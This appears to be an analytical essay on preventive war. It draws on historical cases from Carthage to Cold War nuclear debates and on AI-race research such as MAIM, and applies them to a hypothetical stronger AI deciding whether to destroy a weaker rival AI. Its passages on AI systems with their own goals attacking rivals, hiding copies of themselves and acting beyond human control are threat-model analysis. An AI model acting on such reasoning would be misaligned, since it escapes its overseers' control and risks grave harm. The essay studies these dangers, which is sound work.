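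Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany waged an unprovoked war of aggression. He defined a war as preventive only if the target really intends to attack within a few years. Levy calls this definition self-serving, because it makes Fischer's conclusion about German guilt easier to reach. Levy considers only what the attacker believed, since the question is what motivated the attacker. But those beliefs are hard to establish, because a government that wants conquest can claim to be acting out of fear. German leaders cared a great deal about making the war look defensive. The chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, insisted on waiting for Russia to mobilise first, partly to influence Britain and partly because he thought the Social Democrats in parliament would fund only a defensive war.

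German commanders had also pressed for preventive war in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912, and each time the government refused. Russia's growth alone therefore cannot explain why Germany fought in 1914. Levy points to the army's increasing influence over politicians who knew little about military planning. Other historians emphasise the German elite's fear of socialism and disorder at home. Levy says he can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause.

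Russia's behaviour is also puzzling. If time was on its side, as Copeland's argument about rising states implies, Russia should have avoided a confrontation until 1917. Levy asks whether one side misjudged the shift, whether the two sides were looking at different parts of military power, or whether domestic politics drove their decisions, but he doesn't settle the question. A weaker AI would likewise be sensible to avoid provoking anyone until it was safe, but to do that it would need to know how alarming its growth looks to others.

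### What the statistics show

Organski and Kugler tested their theory on pairs of leading powers since 1860, observing each pair for about twenty years at a time. Major war broke out in five of the ten cases in which one power was overtaking the other, and in none of the ten cases without an overtaking. This fits their theory, but the sample includes only a few wars. It also shows that one power often overtakes another without a major war.

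P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* describes a study by Doran and Parsons of 77 cases in which major powers started wars. The wars were more likely to become extensive if they began when the attacker's growth or decline had suddenly changed pace than if its power was at a peak or low point. This suggests that a sudden change of pace can be dangerous well before or after one state overtakes another. The page expresses scepticism about the study, however, because parts of the method look ad hoc.

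Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, aimed to provide the first general statistical test of preventive-war theory. He found that the preventive motive was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

One explanation, from Levy, is that statistical studies could miss the changes in power that leaders feared most. These studies usually rely on the Correlates of War project, a large collection of historical data on wars and national power, and often combine its measures of military, economic and demographic strength into one index. That works for gradual changes, but the project's figures don't properly capture Levy's examples of sudden jumps, which include Russia's army and railway reforms before 1917, its completion of the trans-Siberian railway, Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme.

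Present power is also a poor guide to what leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson 2015) estimates those expectations with a statistical model of each state's future power. It finds that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This is better evidence for preventive-war theory than Lemke's result is against it, because the theory concerns expected power. But the finding depends on the model's forecasts, and leaders in 1914 or 1941 may have expected something quite different.

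For rivals that are still far behind, Schub's study is the most relevant. A poster of an early version, Schub's *Unfair Fights*, covers 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts among major powers. Schub measured inequality by military spending, with controls for such things as whether the states shared a border and how they were governed. He compared two pairs of states:

| Pair | Relative capabilities (1 = complete dominance) | Estimated chance of preventive conflict |
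|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Iraq, 1976–2002 | 0.44 | 16% |
| United States and Iraq, 1987–2000 | 0.98 | about 37% |

Schub concludes that the risk of conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. He does not find power transitions between near equals, which Organski thought so dangerous, to be especially risky.

The inequality may not have caused all of that difference. A weak state with a powerful enemy has more reason to seek a bomb, so the unequal pairs in the sample may have been unusually hostile from the start. Schub acknowledges that the comparison could be misleading if inequality affects whether a shift is expected at all. A country like the United States can bomb distant targets that Egypt could not reach, and a strong state with many interests abroad will have other reasons to fight.

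An experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers choose the size of the shift in power. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), people bargained in two stages. In each stage, the rising side made an offer, and the declining side accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the rising side's chance of winning a fight increased. People fought fewer preventive wars when the increase was smaller, as the theory predicts. The experiment is good evidence that people understand the incentive, but weak evidence about how often governments act on it when lives are at stake.

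*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds in a formal model that less likely but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Its historical evidence, from major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. If the finding about extreme shifts is right, a weaker AI with a small chance of an enormous leap could be in more danger of attack than one almost certain to make modest progress.

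### Wars that never happened

All the historical studies face a selection problem because they count wars, and the threat of a preventive war can change what both sides do without leading to one. The sides may reach a deal, or the weaker one may expect an attack and give up the growth that would have provoked it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 strong states each expect a weak rival to make a large military advance. In 50 cases the rival is sure it would be attacked and gives up, and in 30 the two sides agree on terms. In the remaining 20 the rival goes ahead because it doubts that the leader will act. The leader attacks in 4 of them. Researchers could get very different results from the same history:

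- If they start from all the expected advances, they find that 4% led to war.
- If they look only at advances that went ahead, they find 20%.
- If they start from the wars, they find a preventive motive in every one.

None of these figures reveals what the leaders would have done in the first 50 cases, where the motive to attack was strongest.

If the most threatening shifts in power rarely go ahead, the pairs of states with the strongest motive for war may fight no more often than other pairs, which could partly explain Lemke's result. A successful preventive war also removes evidence of its cause, because the rival never reaches the strength the attacker feared. Bell and Johnson's forecasts help with this problem, but they cannot account for a programme that a state abandoned before anyone could measure it.

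Lists of famous rivalries have the opposite bias. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. But a rivalry is more likely to look like a threat of displacement if it led to a crisis or a war. Peaceful changes, like the one between Britain and the United States around 1900, are easier to overlook. Similarly, Copeland claims that declining powers brought on all seven of the major wars he examined before 1900, but that doesn't show how many declining powers stayed at peace.

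### From states to AI rivals

German leaders rejected preventive war three times in the nine years before 1914, but two AIs might have much less time to reconsider. Suppose the weaker AI starts with a thousandth of its rival's capability and doubles it every month, while the stronger one doubles every six months. The weaker AI catches up after about a year, but it spends only the last 12 days above 80% of its rival's capability. That stage lasted four years in the earlier example with states. An AI that followed power transition theory and ignored rivals that were far behind would have almost no time to respond once it began to treat one as a threat.

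Schub's nuclear cases involve unequal rivals and a sudden gain in strength, so they are closer to the AI case than Organski and Kugler's great powers are. However, a small nuclear arsenal mostly helps a weak state deter attacks and negotiate better terms, and does not let it conquer a superpower. In Schub's model, the stronger state fights because it expects worse bargains later, not because it fears for its survival. A weaker AI that gained a decisive strategic advantage could destroy the stronger one, which gives the stronger AI a further reason to attack.

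Defeat is also rarely permanent for a large state. Germany lost the First World War and was strong enough to start another in 1939. A preventive war between states therefore tends to bring only temporary safety, while a state that does nothing can usually expect to survive a later defeat. Both reasons for restraint are weaker if AIs can eliminate one another completely. Finding every copy of a rival is difficult, and a surviving copy could grow again, so an attack might still bring only temporary safety. But this does not reassure an AI that expects to be the victim.

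Domestic politics may restrain states in ways that would not affect an AI. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that authoritarian leaders of declining states had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Levy thinks that claim is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant. Voters can punish elected leaders for starting a war, and those leaders can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. An AI with its own goals would have no voters to answer to, and might expect to still exist when the rival caught up. It would then give distant dangers more weight than most politicians do, which makes a preventive attack more attractive in the bargaining models.

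The presence of other strong powers could restrain both. Levy notes that an attacker weakens itself as well as its target, which is especially risky when several other states are nearly as powerful. Copeland expects a declining leader in a world of several great powers to start a major war only if it is much stronger than each of the others. The stronger AI is a thousand times stronger than the small cluster it has discovered, but that lead would not help it against other large AIs. If any exist, it also has to consider how a fight would change its strength relative to theirs.

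## What did states decide when they could have struck a weaker rival early?

Strong states have sometimes seriously considered a preventive attack and decided against it. Historians have a fair idea why, because they can now read many of the memos in which officials argued over such decisions. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945 and China in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, but neither went ahead. Rome, however, did attack Carthage in 149 BC.

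### Rome and Carthage

Carthage was a trading city in what is now Tunisia, and its general Hannibal had come close to defeating Rome. When Rome won the war in 201 BC, it let Carthage keep only ten warships, made it pay an indemnity for fifty years and forbade it to fight even its African neighbours without Rome's permission.

The senator Cato the Elder led the campaign to destroy Carthage. He visited the city in the 150s BC and found it rich again. According to the ancient biographer Plutarch, he then ended every speech, whatever the subject, by calling for its destruction. He expected Carthage to regain the power it had held under Hannibal. His main opponent, Scipio Nasica, wanted to spare the city because he believed Romans would lose their discipline without a rival to fear.

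Carthage's last indemnity payment to Rome fell due in 151 BC. Soon afterwards Carthage went to war against Numidia, a Roman ally, without the permission from Rome that its treaty required, and lost. The defeat was good evidence of how weak Carthage still was, but the breach of the treaty gave Rome a pretext, and Rome declared war in 149 BC.

The Carthaginians then tried something close to Chadefaux's bargain over power. They sent Rome 300 children of leading families as hostages and handed over their weapons, including some 2,000 catapults if the ancient figures are right. Once they had done so, the Roman commanders ordered them to leave the city and settle at least ten miles from the sea. They refused, made new weapons and held out for three years. In 146 BC Rome took the city, burned it and sold the survivors into slavery. Disarming made Carthage's promise of peace believable, but it also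 took away Carthage's only means of holding Rome to a deal.

Nobody can say whether Cato's fear was justified, because Rome destroyed the evidence when it destroyed the city. Rome already dominated the Mediterranean, and most modern historians doubt that Carthage could have threatened it again. But archaeologists have dated Carthage's circular naval harbour to the second century BC, and the ancient historian Appian says it had room for 220 ships, far more than a fleet of ten needed. Rome's motives are also uncertain, since its commanders wanted glory and plunder, and the surviving accounts mostly reflect the Roman side. The attack removed the rival for good, though it took far longer than expected against a city that had just disarmed.

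### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. By later estimates, the United States had about 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's five in 1950, and about 1,700 to 150 in 1954. The gap in warheads grew, but the ratio fell from about sixty to one to about eleven to one. The number of Soviet warheads mattered more than the ratio because the United States had only a few dozen large cities.

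*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that some senior American officers wanted to use the country's atomic lead while it lasted. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior member of the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, advocated a preventive war in a classified memo. In its final report of December 1947, the board urged the country to redefine aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured an early attack.

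General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that reasoning, destroying the force before the enemy can use it is defence. The same reasoning would justify almost any preventive attack, because the attacker decides what the other side's force is for.

The argument became public in August 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Pace writes in *What Are We Waiting For* that Matthews appealed to the American Revolution and called its patriots "aggressors for freedom". The speech caused an uproar. When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

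These men feared a surprise atomic attack far worse than Pearl Harbor. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review from the spring of 1950, described American military capability as "declining relative to the USSR". It expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise attack so heavy that the United States would need much stronger forces to be reasonably sure of surviving it.

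The council considered war as one of four courses, but recommended a rapid military, political and economic build-up instead, partly because it doubted that an attack would settle anything. It thought the United States could strike a powerful atomic blow, but that the country and its allies would then have to fight delaying actions while they prepared for a long war. The historian Holloway reports that a military committee had already concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. According to Gentile, the committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but thought they might also unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

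The National Security Council also had a moral objection. It thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and it described the role of American military power as deterring attack and defeating any aggressor. President Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile cautions that Truman was attributing later ideas about deterrence to a period when planners were mainly thinking about how to win a war.

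His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, took the idea more seriously before he rejected it. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union first tested a thermonuclear device, he privately asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering such a war, and the army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected on moral grounds. Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. That August he told reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and by the end of the year official policy ruled it out.

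The advocates of war were right about what the Soviet Union would be able to do. By the end of the 1950s it had missiles that could reach American cities. But it never used them against the United States, and it broke up in 1991. That outcome was partly luck, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war. If it had, the survivors would probably have judged Anderson's advice more favorably.

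### The United States and China, 1963–64

When China was about to build a bomb, the American lead was even larger. China had no nuclear weapons and the United States had more than 20,000, but President Kennedy still considered attacking. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that this went well beyond talk, although Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed it as just talk.

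Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. One of his advisers recalled that he thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the end of that decade. American officials also feared that Asian governments would accommodate Beijing, and that India and Japan would want their own nuclear weapons.

In a public speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that the United States "will never start a war" (quoted in Bacevich, *Tailors to the Emperor*). Five weeks later he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

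American officials kept looking for other ways to attack China's nuclear plants. William Foster, who headed the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy them. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Foster himself spoke of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing passed off as a mistake. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who had authorised the disastrous Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs prepared a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

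The case against attacking came mainly from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In a study of October 1963, he accepted that China would get the bomb but doubted that it would change much. He reasoned that China's leaders would have strong reason to stay cautious, because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, he also recognised that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory. In terms of the earlier inequality, Kennedy was worried about *P*, the chance that the rival would become powerful. Johnson replied that *m*, the chance that it would then use its power to destroy or subdue the United States, was low.

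In April 1964 Johnson turned to the attack itself. He thought it might miss sites that American intelligence hadn't found, and would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought one large benefit was that India would have less reason to build a bomb. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, later objected that Johnson had given this benefit too little weight and had underestimated the danger of even a small Chinese arsenal. Rathjens argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

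On 15 September 1964, after Kennedy's death, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and Johnson agreed. They left open attacking if war broke out for some other reason, or acting jointly with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest in joint action. Johnson was also running as the peace candidate in the November election, and he wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Burr and Richelson don't claim to know how much the election influenced the decision. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

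American intelligence was wrong about both the target and the timing. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs, and they thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, so a raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked about, would have left that plant standing. Robert Johnson's April study described Lanzhou as incomplete, though it had been producing material good enough for a bomb since January. On 26 August the analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one seven weeks later.

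Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who expected a cautious China were far closer to the truth than Kennedy was. China did not use its bomb as cover for attacks on all its neighbours, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Two of the fears now seem better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and many Americans now see China as their country's main rival, as Kennedy predicted. An attack still would not have been a good idea, because a delay of four or five years in the 1960s would hardly have changed China's position today. But an attacker's view of the threat would depend on whether it cared about the next century or only the next decade.

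### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in March, and China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, was building up a small arsenal.

The reasoning inside the Soviet government is much harder to reconstruct than the American debates. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good, and that other officers thought this was reckless. Fuhrmann says that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it really intended to carry out its threat.

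Whatever it intended, the Soviet Union didn't attack. The Nixon administration indicated that it would not welcome a strike. If an attack had failed, China could already have retaliated with a few nuclear weapons, and a raid on its laboratories would not have affected its vast army and population. In September the Soviet premier flew to Beijing to meet his Chinese counterpart at the airport, and border talks began in October.

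If the Soviet threat was a bluff, it helped persuade China to negotiate. It also gave China's leaders a strong reason to seek American help, which they did within two years. Moscow then faced the hostile neighbour with a growing arsenal that it had feared, and that neighbour was now on good terms with Washington. But China never attacked the Soviet Union, and relations between the two recovered in the 1980s.

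### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

These cases are famous partly because they involved great powers. Fuhrmann and Kreps looked more widely in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collecting every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They write on the politics site Good Authority that they started in 2007, after Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and that they included wartime as well as peacetime attacks.

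Fuhrmann's own survey, which runs a decade longer, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Many took place during ongoing wars. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power station in the 1980s. Fuhrmann classes only two attacks as bolts from the blue, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. In both, Israel needed to destroy just one main facility. He also describes about ten cases in which a government considered or sought an attack that never happened. In one, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute.

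Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear sites, or consider doing so, if they had fought that country before, if it was highly authoritarian, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Israel did not bomb Algeria's nuclear sites, although the two countries were not friendly, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because they had never fought a major war. The countries without nuclear weapons that were attacked were all undemocratic, even though several democracies also built or explored building the bomb.

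Two AIs that have just met have no history of fighting, which on this evidence should make an attack less likely. But Fuhrmann's explanation for the effect of dictatorship implies that an attack is more likely. He suggests that other states find autocrats threatening because their decisions are opaque and nobody at home can restrain them. The weaker AI in the opening case fits that description fairly well, unless it can prove what it wants.

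Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to conflict with individual cases. Indian officials said they expected the world to condemn them, and George W. Bush wrote that he declined to bomb Syria's reactor because of the "severe blowback" that would follow. The conflict may be because Fuhrmann and Kreps count attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Fear of the consequences may stop a frightened government from attacking even if it does little to stop it from planning an attack.

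### Would an AI system hold back for the same reasons?

Carthage could do much less harm than the other targets, which were weak in one respect but strong in others. The Soviet Union lagged in atomic bombs, but American planners thought its army could overrun much of Western Europe. China could have attacked Taiwan. Carthage had almost no fleet, no powerful ally and, by the end, no weapons. On the day of discovery, the weaker AI looks much more like Carthage, so Cold War restraint is weaker evidence about the AI's prospects than it first appears.

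**Doubt about success** would give an AI a reason to hold back whenever the facts supported that doubt, because this reason doesn't depend on human psychology. Destroying seventy cities would not have defeated the Soviet Union, whoever attacked. A weaker AI on a single small cluster is an easier target, at least until it copies itself. The stronger AI might also be better than the CIA at finding hidden sites. But American analysts wrongly expected China to take the same route to the bomb as everyone else, and an AI could make a similar mistake about a rival whose design was unlike its own.

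A stronger AI may fear a wider war, as states have, depending on who else might join in. If the weaker AI has no partners and its developers don't know who attacked it, there may be no wider war to fear. If it does useful work for a large company or a government, an attack on it is also an attack on them. The American advisers who rejected a strike in 1964 were willing to reconsider if the United States was already at war with China, since it would then have less to lose by escalating. A stronger AI already in conflict with the weaker AI's owners might reason the same way.

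**Allies and partners.** States considering a preventive attack have often asked others for help. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union approached the United States about China in 1969 and about South Africa in the 1970s. Fuhrmann reports that Israel asked Iran to join it against Iraq in 1977 and that Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help against Israel. All of these requests failed, and in most cases the attack did not take place. An AI that could strike secretly and alone would have less need to ask for help. But if there were other large AIs, it would want to know that none of them would side with the victim, and it might take a refusal as a sign that the attack was too risky. Allies can also push for war, as Taiwan's leaders did after the Chinese nuclear test.

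It is hard to tell how much moral objections to preventive war influenced even human leaders. Truman and Eisenhower condemned it in public, but they also had practical reasons to avoid it, and Kennedy explored an attack within weeks of promising never to start a war. Ridgway's objection is better evidence, because he made it in private to colleagues who might have preferred another answer. An AI might acquire a similar objection from training on human writing, or its developers might train it to have one. It is unclear whether the objection would survive in a system that had developed its own goals, and nobody has good evidence about how such a system would treat a rival.

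Even an AI that fully shared human morals might not object to a preventive attack on a weaker AI. Much of the horror at preventive war in 1950 came from the prospect of killing millions of civilians. Wiping a few hundred chips need not kill anyone, so an AI could object strongly to bombing Moscow but not to destroying a cluster. It would hesitate only if it thought that the weaker AI's existence or interests mattered morally, or that attacking a party that has done no wrong is unjust in itself.

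**Belief that the rival could be deterred later.** Robert Johnson's argument rested on this belief, as did American policy towards the Soviet Union from the 1950s on. Deterrence works with nuclear weapons because a country that has fallen well behind can still destroy its enemy's cities. Suppose an AI that has overtaken its rival would gain 50 by destroying it without retaliation, but would lose 100 if the rival retaliated. It does better to leave the rival alone if the chance of retaliation is more than one in three.

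The stronger AI can therefore accept being overtaken only if it expects to keep the chance of retaliation above one in three. It might do so by hiding copies of itself or by controlling something its rival needs. But if the weaker AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage, it may be able to disarm the stronger one before destroying it, and the chance of retaliation falls towards zero. American leaders in 1964 had good reason to think that China would never be able to do this to the United States. An AI could think the same of its rival if it expected the rival's growth to level off, but not if it expected explosive growth.

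The American government also included people who disagreed with the president. Kennedy called a nuclear China intolerable before anyone had thoroughly analysed what it would mean, and Johnson's studies arrived over the following year. The stronger AI could do a year's analysis in far less time. But if it asked a thousand copies of itself to check its reasoning, they would probably miss the same errors, and it might take their agreement as confirmation.

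## Would states attack one another's AI projects?

A state might attack a rival's AI project because it is behind and fears the gap will become too wide to close, or because it is ahead and wants to stop anyone else from getting the technology. The stronger AI in the opening case is a leader considering an attack on a laggard, but much of the writing about AI and war concerns laggards attacking leaders. The conclusions of that writing may not apply here, because leaders and laggards have different fears and different means.

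### Catching the leader or keeping a monopoly

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why a state that is behind in AI might attack the leader. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational and well informed, and put their own survival first. If superintelligence could remove China's and Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, both states would have to treat an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. Attacking the project would risk nuclear war, but they might hope to keep a limited attack from escalating. They would also have to attack before the project was finished.

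Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, in which the laggard might not attack. It might not realise what superintelligence would mean, it might not know about the leader's project because the leader keeps it secret, or it might expect to win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and they think a project of this size would probably be impossible to hide. If they are right, a leader is safest when its lead is small, because a rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack.

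Using three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a preventive war is relatively more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than an attempt to prevent one. Hypothetical chances of 3% for a war to preserve a monopoly and 1% for a war to prevent one would fit this conclusion. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks instead of wars, which is a broader category because a state could sabotage a data centre without starting a war.

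In issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in this later version, published by the policy research organisation RAND: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. These correspond roughly to *P*, *s*, the attacker's losses and *m* in the earlier inequality. The table applies the four variables in both directions.

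| Variable | A laggard attacking the leader | A leader attacking a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | The leader's advantage becomes permanent | The leader's monopoly ends |
| Effectiveness of an attack | It has to stop a large, well-defended project | The project is smaller, but other states may start their own |
| Costs of an attack | A more powerful state may retaliate | A weaker state may retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons |
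| Expected conflict | The leader may use its advantage to make extreme demands | The laggard may use its new strength to resist or attack |

According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if states expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The prospect of a lasting advantage gives a laggard a simple reason to attack, but a leader's motive depends more on how long its monopoly would survive without an attack. That motive is strongest when the monopoly is extremely valuable but about to end. If rivals would need twenty years to catch up anyway, attacking them would gain the leader little.

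One likely reason a leader would be readier to attack than a laggard is that it already has AGI. It knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A laggard has to rely on a forecast of a system that nobody has finished, and its opponent is stronger. The stronger AI in the opening case has the leader's advantages in power, but it still has to forecast how its rival will grow.

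### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers hope that a laggard's threat to attack could keep the peace. In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their claim that any state's bid for sole dominance in AI would meet "preventive sabotage by its rivals". The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical damage. States that expect this response should be deterred from making such a bid.

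In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the attacker.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
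3. If both happen, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. The first two steps alone give a 42% chance of a damaging attack. This need not conflict with Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely, because Delaney also counts cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage, which he considers much more likely than missile strikes. The difference between 42% and 25% is the 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a threat could probably fail to keep the peace even if it is quite likely to lead to an attack.

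Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, evaluated the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr's later essay repeats their main objections. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, especially as there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The threat might not slow anyone down, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

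Delaney also presents counterarguments to these objections, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One counterargument is that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no country would respond. An attacker could also start with minor sabotage and escalate gradually, which would show its rival where the limits were. On the number of targets, Delaney points out that computing power is currently quite centralised and relatively easy to damage.

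Gradual escalation needs time, though. If the attacker waits a month between steps and its rival needs only six weeks to finish, the attacker will have to start with something severe or risk being too late. As Delaney also mentions, the leader could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. MAIM therefore works best against slow, visible projects, which give a rival the least reason to panic.

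MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that its supporters should want remote data centres, which an attacker could damage with less loss of life, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersed and hardened data centres, so that a preventive attack would achieve less. Mazarr agrees and argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, because mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM rests on each side's ability to attack first and succeed.

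Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would back up the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and measures that help society withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) similarly recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win or slow the race. Mazarr thinks such measures would be enough because superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. But by Powell's reasoning, many small steps within a year would be as alarming as one leap. Mazarr's proposal therefore depends heavily on the transition taking longer, as he expects it to.

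### Could AI defeat a nuclear power?

Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with a far larger economy and much better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A laggard with nuclear weapons would therefore have much less to fear from the leader. To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy almost every enemy nuclear weapon at once or intercept all the survivors, and it could not test either plan under real conditions. The laggard could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways of delivering a bomb.

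The leader would face the same difficulty as an AI hunting a rival's hidden copies. If the laggard had 300 warheads on separate launchers and the leader had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the leader's chance of destroying them all would be only about 5%. But a flaw in a shared command system could disable many launchers together, so it is very important that the laggard can keep such systems isolated.

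If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that lags in AI can tolerate its rival building superintelligence first, and a leader would be reckless to bomb such a state to keep its monopoly. But his argument doesn't apply to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. A leader that wanted to keep its monopoly might attack that country and leave its nuclear-armed rivals alone.

Leaders' beliefs could matter more than whether Fearon is right. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, even if their expectations are wrong. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which discusses Fearon's doubts, also concludes that an unjustified fear of a first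 strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. It adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could both expect to win a war. For example, one might not know that the other's hackers had already compromised its systems.

Clark concludes from the RAND paper that explaining to political leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, though keeping them ignorant is not a good policy either. According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

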